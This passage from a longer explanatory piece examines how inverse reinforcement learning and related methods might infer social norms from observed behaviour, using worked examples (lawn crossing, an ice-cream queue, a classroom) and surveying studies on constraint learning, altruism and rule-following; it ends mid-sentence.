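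Scobee and Sastry describe two ways to estimate what people would do without the constraint. The observer can assume a simple goal, such as reaching the destination quickly, or can watch people in the same setting before the constraint existed. Their test with people used the second method. From recordings of people walking across an empty floor, they learned a reward that favoured short routes. They then recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. The program correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle of the floor, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three free squares as blocked.

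Observers can rarely film a community before it adopts a norm. They could film people elsewhere who don't have the norm, but those people might want different things. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers usually take the rewards as known because many combinations of rewards and constraints would explain the same demonstrations. The usual method therefore assumes, rather than discovers, that people want to cross the lawn, and when they don't cross, it attributes this to a constraint.

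### Mud on the lawn

The lawn may be too muddy to cross. Mud would make crossing unavailable, just as the rule would, so it also makes the film 1,250 times more likely. Filming 200 walkers instead of 20 would strengthen both explanations by the same factor, so the odds of rule versus mud would not change.

Scobee and Sastry deliberately use the same method to find rules and physical limits. In their example, a general model of driving allows speeds of up to 500 km/h and very rapid acceleration. On a particular road, a speed limit rules out driving above 100 km/h, and a particular car's engine rules out accelerating faster than 4 m/s². Their volunteers were avoiding a physical object, so the test shows that the program can find obstacles, but not that it can recognize a norm.

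A delivery robot in the park may not need to distinguish a norm against crossing the lawn from a desire to avoid mud, since it should stay off the lawn in either case. The difference matters once the mud dries, or if the robot's wheels can handle mud.

Filming again in a dry week would help. If mud was the reason, about 30% of walkers should now cross, so another 20 walkers without a crossing would favour the rule over mud by 1,250 to 1. Like watching customers at a stand with two tills, this strategy can rule out only explanations that the observer has thought of. Perhaps people in this town dislike walking on grass, in which case the 30% estimate was wrong. The observer could check that on a different lawn, but none of these films would show whether walkers demand that others keep off the grass, which would make keeping off it a norm.

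### When somebody breaks the rule

Suppose a 21st walker crosses the lawn. If the rule is a hard constraint, one that nobody ever violates, the probability of this film is zero and the program must reject the rule, even though 20 people complied. It would also conclude that there is no constraint against cutting in at the ice-cream stand, because 5 in 100 customers do. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this problem. It is serious for learning norms, since a norm needs only enough followers and most norms have some violators.

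Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, replace the ban with a penalty to model people who normally obey a rule but make exceptions, such as drivers who break the speed limit in an emergency. Their program learns a reward from the demonstrations, and the penalty is the difference between that reward and the one people would have without the constraint.

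With β = 1, the lawn penalty follows from the odds of crossing. Free walkers cross with odds of 30 to 70, and the filmed walkers crossed with odds of 1 to 20:

ln(30/70) − ln(1/20) = −0.85 + 3.00 = 2.15

The behavior of the 21 walkers in the film is about 75 times more likely with a penalty of 2.15 than with no penalty, so the violator weakens the evidence for a rule but does not eliminate it.

The same kind of subtraction produced the penalty of 6.74 for cutting in. Glazier and colleagues' method is in effect ordinary IRL with part of the reward specified in advance, so the penalty includes anything that the known part leaves out, such as a dislike of wet shoes. A large enough reward can also outweigh a penalty, but it can never outweigh a hard constraint. If the path floods and crossing becomes worth 5 more than before, a model with a penalty of 2.15 predicts that 88% of walkers will cross.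 That may be right for a lawn, but it would be wrong for a norm that people uphold even when breaking it would gain them a great deal.

*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) instead infers constraints that limit an average. In the park, such a constraint might allow an average of 5 crossings per 100 walks, so occasional crossings would fit the rule. The method still requires the reward to be known.

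### Comparing people with different goals

If everyone in a video walks from the gate to the café, a program might infer that the pond is off limits just because nobody goes near it. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, warn that constraint-learning methods tend to forbid everything the demonstrator didn't do. To avoid this, they use demonstrations of several tasks and look for one constraint that applies to all of them. For example, people should avoid breaking plates whether they are making toast or washing the dishes.

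Their program is given the reward for each task. It proposes a constraint and finds the best way to do each task while respecting it. It then revises the constraint to penalize behavior that appears in its solutions but not in the demonstrations, and repeats the process. Since the same constraint has to fit every task, a few people visiting the pond are enough to stop the program from learning a constraint against going there.

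Kim and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, with ten routes to learn from. A program trained on only one route inferred walls that didn't exist and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a separate constraint from each route and combining the results also failed. When the program learned a single constraint from all ten routes, it approximately recovered the real walls.

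Recovering a constraint exactly would take far more variety. Kim and colleagues' proof requires as many distinct expert policies as there are pairs of states and actions, which would mean 30 policies in a problem with 10 states and 3 actions. The constraint must also keep each expert from getting a higher reward. Kim and colleagues argue that exact recovery is too strong a goal. They prove that, with enough similar tasks, a machine can do about as well as the experts on new ones, and about as safely, without knowing the constraint everywhere.

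In the park, observing people with different goals helps to rule out individual desires. One person who walks around the lawn to reach the café might just like the path. If people heading for the café, the library and the bus stop all walk around the lawn, their separate destinations don't explain the detour. A muddy lawn could still explain it, because mud gets in everyone's way.

In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that what each person wants is known in advance. They gave their program 20 simulated routes across a small grid, half from walkers who preferred grass and half from walkers who preferred rocks, without labelling which were which. The program repeatedly estimated which type of walker produced each route, fitted a reward for each type, and looked for forbidden tiles among those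 that nobody visited. It learned which terrain each type preferred and correctly marked the water tiles as forbidden, but it also wrongly marked some ordinary tiles that no walker had happened to visit.

In this small test, treating people with different tastes as one type did little harm to what the program learned about their shared constraints. Over 50 repetitions, a score that combines missed and false constraints, where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.891 with one type and 0.907 with two. Scores varied between repetitions by much more than the difference between these averages.

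The designer also has to specify in advance how many types there are, and the program can learn only hard constraints. The designer must also set how much a new constraint has to improve the fit before the program adds it. Shah and colleagues warn that if this threshold is too low, the program will treat a tile that walkers merely dislike as forbidden, which amounts to mistaking a desire for a norm. The water in the simulation was impassable, so the experiment again tested whether the program could find physical barriers.

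Newer work still usually starts from known rewards. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method for simulated robots that needs no recordings of violations. The method learns from the demonstrations how actions change the state, then generates nearby alternatives that would have earned more reward and treats them as examples of what the constraint forbids. It also looks for places where a demonstrator could gain by going a little further but doesn't. For example, a walker who follows the edge of a lawn would save time by stepping onto it, so something is presumably stopping them.

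### Recognizing the plan first

Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, also compare what people do with what they could have done, but without using probabilities. Their program has a plan library, a list of the ways to break each goal down into smaller tasks, and assumes that everyone uses the same one. It works out a person's plan and goal from their actions, then generates every other plan that would reach the same goal from the same starting point. Anything that appears in these alternatives but not in the person's own plan becomes a possible prohibition, unless the program has seen somebody do it. Anything people do every time they pursue the goal becomes a possible obligation.

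Suppose the library contains a route from Aberdeen to Paris through London, but travellers always go another way. The program would list a possible prohibition on passing through London while travelling. It attaches each norm to a task, so the prohibition wouldn't apply to people who are in London for some other reason.

This approach improves on Scobee and Sastry's by inferring each person's goal instead of being given it, and by looking for obligations as well as prohibitions. But it doesn't estimate how attractive the alternatives were. If the route through London is slow and expensive, people will avoid it even if no norm forbids it, and the program will still list a prohibition. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge this problem, and also note that a place will seem forbidden if the only roads to it run through forbidden places.

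Another version allows for violations by dividing the number of times people avoided something by the number of times they did it, and keeping the prohibition if the result is above a threshold. With a threshold of 10, it would keep a prohibition on London if 19 travellers avoided it and 1 didn't, but not if 9 avoided it and 1 didn't. The designer can't work out where to set the threshold from the travellers' behaviour.

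There is little evidence that the approach works. Oren and Meneguzzi mention an unpublished simulation of drivers on a road network, in which a simpler version of the method found the right norms when every driver complied, but produced many false obligations when it had only a few journeys to learn from. They left a detailed evaluation of the full method to future work.

### Norms that depend on what happened before

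Ordinary IRL scores an action by the state in which someone takes it, regardless of how they got there. Arnold and colleagues constructed an example with three states and two norms in which the state alone doesn't determine the correct action. The states are abstract, but they could be the left bank of a river, a footbridge, and the right bank. Someone on the left bank must step onto the bridge and then continue to the right bank. Someone on the right bank must step onto the bridge and then not return, which leaves only the left bank. People who follow both norms walk back and forth across the river, so the correct action on the bridge alternates between going right and going left.

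No reward function over these three states can make that behaviour the only optimal one. By a standard theorem, any such reward has at least one optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state. That policy always leaves the bridge in the same direction, so it breaks one of the norms. If the reward made both directions equally good, people could alternate but would have no reason to.

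Arnold and colleagues put the failure rate of any such policy at 50%. That is correct when the policy is compared with the demonstrations, in which people reach the bridge equally often from each side. A machine acting on its own could fail more often. If it always goes right, it will cross the river once and then turn back to the right bank every time it steps onto the bridge. Without a memory, it can do no better than choose each direction with equal probability, which fails half the time.

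An observer who filmed the bridge would see 50 of 100 people go right and 50 go left. Using the softmax, the observer would infer a difference in value of ln(50/50) = 0 and conclude that people don't care which way they go, even though they follow a strict norm perfectly. Filming more crossings would make the observer more confident in this wrong conclusion.

Waiting one's turn depends on history too. In a line, people's positions show who arrived first, so a state such as "two people ahead of me" contains everything a customer needs to know. At a crowded bar with no line, the bartender has to remember who came first, because where people are standing doesn't show whose turn it is.

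If the state records which side the agent entered the bridge from, a simple penalty for turning back produces the correct behaviour. But Arnold and colleagues argue that to cover every conceivable norm, a state would have to include everything that had happened so far. No state would then occur twice, so the learner couldn't apply what it had seen to anything new. Even a short memory creates many states, since 10 possible situations give 100,000 different sequences of five. The learner could instead keep only the morally relevant history, or group morally similar states together, but Arnold and colleagues say that either step would have to come from outside IRL.

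They are right about plain IRL, which takes its states as given, but the demonstrations can help the observer choose the states. The observer can compare a model that ignores where walkers came from with one that remembers it. The model without memory gives each choice on the bridge a probability of 1/2, while the model with memory can give it a probability close to 1. After 20 choices, the film is then about a million times more likely under the model with memory. The observer can therefore use more film of the same kind to find out whether a particular piece of history matters, but could never use it to tell the rule from the mud. The observer also has to think of that piece of history and have a record of it. If someone steps aside at the bar because of a promise made last month, the observer can't learn the reason from any amount of film of the bar.

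Some newer methods search directly for rules about the order of events. *ILCL* (2025) learns constraints written in logic, and its experiments compare it with methods that consider only the current state and action. The researchers gave every method features related to the true constraint, so they had already decided what the methods should keep track of.

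## Actions that benefit the actor and actions that benefit the community

A customer at the ice-cream stand may wait to benefit the people ahead, because of the norm, or to avoid a scene, and the film looks the same in each case. This supports Malle, Bello and Scheutz's first objection to IRL, that it can't distinguish benefits to the actor from benefits to the community.

### One number, several motives

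With β at 1, the film showed that waiting was worth 2.94 more to the customers than cutting in. To see what could make up that number, suppose that each customer comes alone and finds one party ahead, a family of four who order together. Serving the family takes a minute. If a minute is worth 1 to everybody, waiting costs the customer 1, and cutting in would cost the family 4 in total. (These sums ignore discounting.)

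Let b be the benefit to the family when the customer waits, which is 4 here. The altruism weight, λ, is the number by which the customer multiplies other people's rewards when adding them to their own. Let w be the value the customer puts on following the norm for its own sake. Then

−1 + λb + w = 2.94, so λb + w = 3.94

This equation has two unknowns, so more than one combination of λ and w satisfies it. A customer who cares nothing for the norm would need a λ of 0.985, which means counting a stranger's minute almost the same as their own. The equation also holds for a customer who cares nothing for the family and has a w of 3.94, or for one with a λ of 0.5 and a w of 1.94.

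A selfish motive, the fear of being shouted at, adds a third unknown. A customer who sees a 40% chance of being shouted at for not waiting, and gives avoiding this a weight of 9.85, has a reason to wait worth 0.4 × 9.85 = 3.94. That customer would wait exactly as often as the altruist and the norm-follower.

The difference matters when someone sends a robot to fetch an ice cream. If the robot has learned the altruist's reward, it will go ahead of people whenever it saves more time than they lose. If it has learned the norm-follower's reward, it will stay in line, and if it has learned to avoid scenes, it will cut in when nobody is looking.

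The analysis of the film used a single feature for cutting in, but a designer could add more. In their 2020 chapter, Malle and colleagues accept that a reward function can include an agent's own goals, other people's interests and ethical rules. But extra features don't help if they always change together. In a film where every customer stands behind a family of four, cutting in always breaks the norm and causes others a loss of 4. Filming 10,000 customers would make the estimate of 3.94 more precise, but it wouldn't show how much of that comes from breaking the norm and how much from the loss to others.

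### Changing who benefits

Suppose the observer also films customers who arrive behind a couple. Serving the couple still takes a minute, so the customer still loses a minute by waiting, but b falls to 2. A third film shows customers behind people who can't order yet because they are waiting for a friend. Going ahead of them delays nobody, so b is 0. The three explanations now predict different shares of customers who wait.

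| Explanation | Family ahead | Couple ahead | Nobody delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism only (λ = 0.985, w = 0) | 95% | 73% | 27% |
| Some of each (λ = 0.5, w = 1.94) | 95% | 87% | 72% |
| Norm only (λ = 0, w = 3.94) | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The observer can also estimate λ from the customers' choices. If 87 of 100 customers wait behind couples, waiting is worth ln(87/13) = 1.90 more than cutting in. The drop from 2.94 to 1.90 comes from removing 2 units of benefit, so λ is 1.04/2 = 0.52. With 100 customers in each film, the 95% confidence interval for λ runs from about 0 to 1.06, which excludes almost no values of interest. Because the films show different situations, more footage improves the estimate. With 1,000 customers in each film, the interval runs from 0.35 to 0.69.

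This calculation assumes that w stays the same when b changes, but w may change too. Cutting ahead of a family with small children may be a worse violation than cutting ahead of a couple, and most people would probably see nothing wrong with going ahead of someone who isn't ready. Malle and colleagues expect demand to rise with the severity of a violation's consequences. If w is 0.985 times b, a norm-follower will behave exactly like the altruist in the table, whatever the value of b in the situations the observer films. Telling them apart would take another kind of evidence, such as people's opinions of what a customer ought to do.

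Fear of being shouted at can look like either altruism or a norm. If the family do the shouting, a couple may make only half as much noise, so fear will look like altruism. If the seller does the shouting, fear will look like a norm. The observer could film a place where customers can cut in without anyone noticing. Fear should no longer keep customers from cutting in there, but an altruist would still wait.

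### Giving and taking in the laboratory

Economists run experiments like this with money. In the dictator game, a "dictator" decides how to divide a sum with a stranger, who has no say. Many dictators give something away even when they are anonymous. For a long time, the usual explanation was that people care about how much others receive, which amounts to a positive λ.

*Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) compared two versions of the dictator game. In the standard version, the dictator starts with $10 and the other person with nothing, and the dictator can give any whole number of dollars. In the second, both start with $5, and the dictator can give or take up to $5. The possible outcomes are the same in both versions. A dictator who wants to finish with $8 gives $2 in the first version and takes $3 in the second.

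Krupka and Weber first measured the norm separately from the behaviour. They asked 199 people to rate how socially appropriate each choice was, and offered a bonus for giving the same rating as most other people in the session. The bonus encouraged participants to report what they thought the shared view was, not their own. On a scale from −1 to 1, finishing with $8 scored −0.44 when it meant giving $2 and −0.67 when it meant taking $3. An equal split scored 0.87 in the giving version and 0.93 in the taking version.

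A different group then played for real money, with 52 dictators in the standard version and 54 in the version with taking. Excluding nine dictators who gave away more than half, 17% split the money equally in the standard version and 37% did in the version with taking. Altruism that depends only on how much each person ends up with can't explain this difference, because a dictator with any given λ faces the same outcomes in both versions.

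The next step resembles IRL closely. Krupka and Weber fitted a softmax to the dictators' choices, with one weight for the money they kept and one for the appropriateness rating of what they did. The weights were 0.656 per dollar and 1.858 per point on the scale. Moving from the least appropriate rating to the most appropriate is a change of 2 points, so it was worth

2 × 1.858 / 0.656 = $5.66

to the average dictator. The same calculation on data from two earlier experiments gave $5.68 and $2.67. Krupka and Weber describe people's willingness to pay as fairly constant, at roughly $5, although the last figure is noticeably lower.

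In one of those earlier experiments, by Lazear, Malmendier and Weber, dictators could leave with the $10 before the game began, without the stranger ever learning there had been a game. Average giving fell by about half. Someone who gives because they want the stranger to have money shouldn't leave, because the stranger then gets nothing. People rated leaving at −0.07, against −0.82 for staying and keeping everything, so a person who cares about the norm can leave while barely violating it.

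None of this shows that λ is zero. Krupka and Weber's fitted reward has no term for the other person's money. Within one version of the game, appropriateness rises with the amount given until the split is equal, so the fit would give an altruist a high weight on appropriateness. Only the comparison between versions can separate altruism from concern for appropriateness, and altruism could explain that difference too, because an altruist who minds taking money more than failing to give it would also split equally more often in the version with taking. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015), in *Norms Make Preferences Social*, mention evidence that people's generosity responds to its price, which supports ordinary altruism. They also describe a rival account of the dictators who leave, in which people give to look generous, to others or to themselves, a motive close to the selfish one at the ice-cream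 stand.

Raters' own interests might also bias their ratings. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in a paper also called *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, asked dictators, recipients and people with no stake in the game, and found that the reported norms were stable across the three groups.

### A rule that helps nobody

In the last column of the table, b is 0, so altruism has no effect. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov designed such a task. They gave people a rule that cost them more money the longer they followed it. Breaking the rule affected nobody else, so a person who cares only about how much money everyone gets should break it at once.

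They then found that people who followed the rule for longer also gave more in dictator games. If both behaviours come from respect for norms, giving should depend on what the norm is. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov point out that when a dictator has earned the money, the norm may be to keep it. In that case, their model predicts that both strong and weak norm-followers will keep everything.

They also used a public goods game, in which group members can pay into a common pot that benefits everyone. Without telling the participants, they grouped together those who had followed the rule longest. These groups kept cooperating, while cooperation in groups of rule-breakers fell quickly. In groups formed without this sorting, following the rule didn't predict how much a person contributed. If rule-followers simply cared more about others, they should have contributed more in these groups too. Kimbrough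 and Vostroknutov conclude that rule-followers were following a norm of cooperating as long as others do.

In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) ran simplified versions of the task with 14,034 people online. Each participant started with 20 units of money, which fell by one unit a second, and had to move a circle across the screen past a red traffic light. The rule was to wait for green. Waiting used up about half of what they could have earned, and jumping the light hurt nobody. About 70% waited, compared with 58% among people who had first answered questions checking that they understood what waiting would cost them.

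This finding has held up well. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov originally found a rate of 62.5%. Gächter and colleagues report 60% in a university laboratory in Nottingham and 53% among 10- to 20-year-olds in Berlin. A different task, in which people sorted balls into buckets, gave an average of 56% across five countries.

Gächter and colleagues then added other motives one at a time. In a new baseline, 55% of participants waited. When jumping the light also cancelled a $1 donation to the Red Cross, 61% waited. Adding a 10% chance of losing all their money for breaking the rule barely changed this (62%), while a 90% chance raised it to 78%. On the softmax scale, the donation added about 0.3 to the value of waiting, and raising the chance of punishment from 10% to 90% added about 0.8.

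These sizes for altruism and fear depend on the design of the experiment. A dollar for a charity is a more remote benefit than a minute for the family in front, and the donation could have been larger. The experimenters also set the rule, so some participants may have followed it out of deference to them. But the baseline shows that many people will give up something of value to follow a rule that benefits nobody, and a learner without a term for this will attribute their behaviour to something else.

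The experiments also suggest that w isn't a fixed taste. Participants decided whether they would follow the rule if different shares of other people disapproved of breaking it. When at most a fifth disapproved, 35% followed the rule, compared with 56% when more than four-fifths disapproved. So part of w depends on how many others people think disapprove, and a film of the queue doesn't record those beliefs.

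### Weighing relatives, neighbours and strangers

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, set out to explain how children learn how much weight to give to different people's interests. Their learner watches people make choices and infers those weights. In their model, a person adds up their own welfare and everyone else's:

U = (1 − c) × own welfare + c × Σⱼ αⱼ × welfare of person j

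Here c measures how much the person cares about others in general, and αⱼ is the weight on person j. The model predicts choices with the usual softmax.

Learning a separate α for every person would be infeasible, because each new person would add an unknown. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues instead build α from relationships. Their model has weights for oneself, relatives, members of one's own group, all people, cooperation with particular partners, and cooperation within a wider community. A person's α for someone is the sum of the weights for every relationship that applies, plus any adjustment for personal feelings.

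Suppose a customer puts a weight of 0.5 on herself, 0.25 on relatives, 0.15 on people from her town and 0.1 on everybody. Then c is 0.5, and α works as λ did at the ice-cream stand. It is 0.1 for a stranger from elsewhere, 0.25 for a stranger from her town, and 0.5 for a cousin who lives there. An observer who has learned these weights can predict how she will treat a cousin the observer has never seen.

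The learner also assumes that the weights of people in the same group cluster around a group average. It infers this average along with each individual's weights, so it can learn something about the whole group from a few observations of some members. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call these averages group moral norms, but an average of what members care about is not a norm in Malle and colleagues' sense, because it doesn't include any demands that members make on each other.

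In the test, the learner observed a simulated society of 20 agents, each of which had one relative and belonged to one of two groups. It saw up to 2,000 choices, mostly by its own relative and members of its own group. It quickly learned the weights of those agents, but its estimates for the other group remained very uncertain. The amounts of gain and loss changed with each choice, giving the learner variation that a film of one queue lacks.

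The learner also had the advantage of knowing how much welfare every outcome gave to everyone. But this means the model can explain an act that helps someone else and leaves the actor worse off only as altruism. If customers wait purely because of the norm, with a w of 3.94, the learner would give them a λ of 0.985 when they are behind families. When they are behind couples, where they wait just as often, it would need a λ of 1.97, which implies that they care about a stranger's time twice as much as their own. A learner that observed both situations would estimate a λ between these values and so mistake the effect of the norm for altruism.

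### When several people choose at once

At the stand, the customer made a decision while the family stood there. In a shared kitchen or on a busy road, everyone makes decisions, and the result of one person's action depends on what the others do, so an observer has to infer several reward functions together.

Researchers who study this usually assume an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that one equilibrium can fit many sets of rewards, and that choosing a different set may even change the kind of game the players are in. Single-agent results on identifiability don't fully carry over. The paper explains that they give only an average reward for each action, taken over the other players' possible actions.

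Modelling people's choices as noisy makes it easier to infer their rewards. In a quantal response equilibrium, each person's policy is a softmax response to everyone else's. In the games covered by *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026), this equilibrium is unique for given rewards, so an observer at least knows what behaviour to expect under each candidate set of rewards. The paper gives conditions under which the behaviour identifies the competing players' rewards. When those conditions fail, its algorithm returns the set of all rewards that fit the behaviour rather than a single answer.

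Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, take on the division between self-interest and altruism directly. They assume that each agent's total reward has two parts:

Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ × (average of the other agents' r)

The intrinsic reward, rᵢ, depends on the situation and on the agent's own action. An agent with a λ of 0 ignores everyone else, and an agent with a λ of 1 values the others' average reward as much as its own. An agent with a λ of −1 wants to harm others as much as it wants to benefit itself. Because the formula takes an average, its λ isn't directly comparable with the λ in the ice-cream stand example, where the customer added up the minutes of all four family members. Using the average of those minutes instead would turn a λ of 0.985 into 3.94.

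Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that watching one group leaves the intrinsic rewards uncertain even if the observer already knows every λ, because the rewards may still have been shaped in the way that moved them around in the queue. Cao and colleagues dealt with that ambiguity by watching the same person in a second environment. Villin and Dimitrakakis instead watch the person with different partners. A new partner acts differently, so the same action leads to different results, much as it would in a new environment.

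Their main theorem concerns n-player games with a pool of n + 1 agents. If the observer knows each agent's policy exactly and has seen each agent in two groups that differ enough, the observer can identify every λ exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant. This technical condition on the groups concerns how an agent's actions change the state in each one. In practice, the agent's partners must behave in clearly different ways. Three agents are enough for a two-player game, since they can form three pairs.

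### Why a second partner helps

The idea behind the proof works on a small scale at the ice-cream stand. Suppose Ana sometimes arrives behind Bo and sometimes behind Cem. Behind Bo, waiting is worth 2.94 more to her than cutting in, and behind Cem it is worth 1.94 more. Bo loses 4 if she cuts in, because he is in a hurry, and Cem loses 2. If r is the part of the difference that comes from Ana's own reward, then

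r + 4λ = 2.94 and r + 2λ = 1.94

so λ is 0.5 and r is 0.94. With Bo alone, the observer would have had only the first equation.

The observer also has to find out how much Bo and Cem lose, and can infer this from the choices they make themselves. When Bo arrives behind someone, his behaviour shows how much he dislikes waiting.

*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* gives the full proof in an appendix, which considers whether an observer who has the wrong λ for an agent could adjust something else to hide the mistake. If the observer wrongly thinks Ana's λ is 0.25, they could make her behaviour fit again by raising their estimate of her own reward for waiting by 1, which makes up for the missing concern for Bo. But with Cem, the missing concern amounts to only 0.5, so no single correction works for both.

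An observer could also double what Bo and Cem lose, since 0.25 × 8 equals 0.5 × 4. That would fit Ana's choices perfectly but not Bo's, because an observer who doubled Bo's dislike of waiting would expect him to cut in more often than he does.

In a game with many states, the observer could also try to hide the mistake with shaping, by changing the value of the states Ana passes through. The condition on the groups rules this out, because the only such change that fits both groups adds the same constant to every state. The appendix goes through the three options in turn and concludes that none of them works, alone or in combination.

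The argument works only if the partners have something to gain or lose. If Bo and Cem were equally happy whatever happened, Ana's λ would multiply a constant, and an observer could not learn it by watching her. Villin and Dimitrakakis also acknowledge that the condition on the groups is hard to check in practice, particularly when people make mistakes or the observer doesn't know β. In their experiments they use as many groups as are available and measure the remaining uncertainty with a Bayesian calculation.

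### Random games and a kitchen

They tried two ways of inferring the rewards. The first extends ordinary Bayesian IRL. It proposes rewards, computes the equilibrium they would produce, and checks how well that equilibrium predicts the recordings. The second, which they prefer, estimates each agent's policy from the recordings alone and then searches for rewards under which each policy is close to a softmax response to the others. This avoids computing an equilibrium for every candidate set of rewards, and it doesn't require the agents to have reached one.

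The main test used randomly generated games with 512 states, five actions and three players at a time. The players came from a pool of four agents, which gave four possible groups. Each agent had a λ between −5 and 5 and a random set of actions that it found rewarding. Every method got 200 recordings of 1,000 steps, and methods that used several groups divided the recordings among those groups. The table gives the error in the inferred λ, on a scale where random guessing scores 1.

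| Method | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Policies first, then rewards | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Rewards directly | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | – | 0.855 |
| MAAIRL | – | 3.313 |

The last two are earlier methods for inferring several agents' rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted them to include λ but not to learn from several groups. The first did little better than guessing, and the second did much worse, even though both got the true value of β.

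With the preferred method, observing four groups instead of one cut the error by a factor of nearly 15, without any additional data. The second row fits less well with the argument that several groups are essential, because the direct method did well with only one. But that method assumes that agents play a particular equilibrium, and the simulated agents did. It was less reliable in games with four players, where Villin and Dimitrakakis found that inferring λ from one group was extremely difficult and that using five groups helped a great deal.

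An error of 0.024 is small compared with guessing, but the range of λ was wide. If guessing means picking a value between −5 and 5 at random, an error of 0.024 corresponds to typically being off by about 0.6. An observer could distinguish a very altruistic agent from one that tries to harm the community, but could still mistake a selfish agent for one with a λ of 0.5.

The second test was a simulated kitchen loosely based on the video game *Overcooked*. It had three chefs, who worked two at a time. One wanted to deliver dishes, one wanted to cook them, and one wanted both. All were selfish or slightly hostile, with a λ between −0.25 and 0, and they could block each other from the cooking pot. After learning from 1,000 recordings, an AI took the place of one chef. It combined that chef's inferred reward with the partner's, using a λ that the researchers chose from −8 to 8. They wanted to make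 the AI kind to its partner even though it had learned from selfish or hostile chefs.

When the preferred method used data from all three pairs of chefs, the partner did about as well as with an AI given everyone's true rewards. The average error was 0.025, compared with 0.330 when the method used data from only one pair and 0.548 for an AI that copied the recorded behaviour.

With MAMQL the error was 0.450, and raising the AI's altruism, λ, didn't make its partner better off. In some cases the partner did worse. MAMQL's estimate of the chefs' altruism was not especially bad, with an error of 0.080, but its error for their intrinsic rewards, or what they wanted, was 0.330, compared with 0.016 for the preferred method. An AI with a wrong idea of what its partner wants will act on that idea more strongly when its λ goes up. A designer who wants a considerate robot therefore needs the intrinsic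 rewards at least as much as λ.

### How far this reaches

Every demonstrator in the kitchen and the random games was a simulated agent that behaved according to the formula. These tests show that the calculation works when its assumptions are true, but people in a queue break several of those assumptions. Other researchers have estimated altruism from the choices of people in two cultural groups.

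Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that the agents know each other's intrinsic rewards. They consider this reasonable for people who know each other, and point out that otherwise behaviour would change as people got to know one another. Strangers at an ice-cream stand usually can't tell who is in a hurry. If Ana doesn't realize that Bo has a train to catch, she will cut in more often than one would expect from her λ, and the observer will think she is less considerate than she is.

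Each agent also has the same λ towards everyone. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built their whole model on the opposite assumption, that people care more about relatives and members of their own group. If Ana is Bo's cousin, she may have one λ for him and another for Cem:

r + 4λ_Bo = 2.94 and r + 2λ_Cem = 1.94

These two equations have three unknowns, so the observer still cannot determine all three. Watching Ana with several relatives and several strangers could help if she treats all her relatives alike and the observer knows which people are her relatives.

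The games are also symmetric, meaning that swapping the players doesn't change how the game works. Villin and Dimitrakakis give trading in markets and football as real examples. The theorem as they state it doesn't cover interactions between a seller and a customer, or a teacher and a student, because they have different actions available to them.

For learning norms, the most important omission is w, the term for what people demand of each other. The formula only has terms for what an agent wants and what others want, so if people follow a norm anyway, an observer has to explain their compliance using the other terms. For example, Ana's numbers fit a customer who loses 1 by waiting, has a λ of 0.5, and puts a value of 1.94 on following the norm. The observer got her λ right, but inferred an intrinsic reward of +0.94 for waiting, as if she enjoyed it.

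This happens because the norm was equally strong with both partners. If it had been stronger with Bo, who had more to lose, the extra compliance would have looked like altruism and raised λ. Fixing Ana's own reward for waiting at −1 in advance, as Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' approach would do, attributes all of the norm's effect to λ.

Both mistakes affect a machine designed to be kind to Ana. If it infers that she enjoys waiting, it will leave her standing in line longer the more weight it gives to her happiness.

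## Norms that hold for some roles and not for others

The norm at the ice-cream stand applies to everyone. Malle and colleagues base their second objection to IRL on a classroom, where students have to raise a hand before speaking but the teacher doesn't. Working through this example with numbers shows where IRL goes wrong and what is needed to correct it.

### One reward function for the whole class

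Suppose an observer films several lessons and finds 300 moments when somebody has something to say. Students have something to say in 200 of them, and they raise a hand 190 times and just start talking 10 times. The teacher has something to say in the other 100, and raises a hand 5 times and just starts talking 95 times.

Pooling means fitting one reward function to the demonstrations of several people as if they were one. The pooled film contains 195 raised hands and 105 occasions when someone started talking. With β at 1, the softmax gives

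Q(raise a hand) − Q(start talking) = ln(195/105) = 0.62

A person with this reward would raise a hand 65% of the time, but students do it 95% of the time and the teacher 5%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in reward runs from 0.38 to 0.86. With ten times as much film, it would narrow to between 0.54 and 0.69, and the observer would be more certain of a number that is wrong for everyone in the room.

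The difference also depends on who talks most. If the observer films lectures instead, the teacher might make 200 of the choices and the students 100. With everyone's habits unchanged, the observer would then record 105 raised hands and 195 cases of talking without asking. The difference would be −0.62, and the observer would conclude that people in this school prefer to talk without asking.

Under the pooled reward of 0.62, the observer expects about 65 raised hands from the teacher and sees 5, so the teacher looks like a persistent offender. This is the error Malle and colleagues had in mind. The observer also judges students too leniently. The pooled reward predicts that people will call out 35% of the time, so a student who calls out 30% of the time seems slightly better behaved than average, even though that is six times the students' real rate.

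### Adding a feature for the role

If the observer fits the two groups separately, the difference is ln(190/10) = 2.94 for the students and ln(5/95) = −2.94 for the teacher. A single reward function can produce the same result if it has a feature that is 1 when the speaker is the teacher and 0 otherwise:

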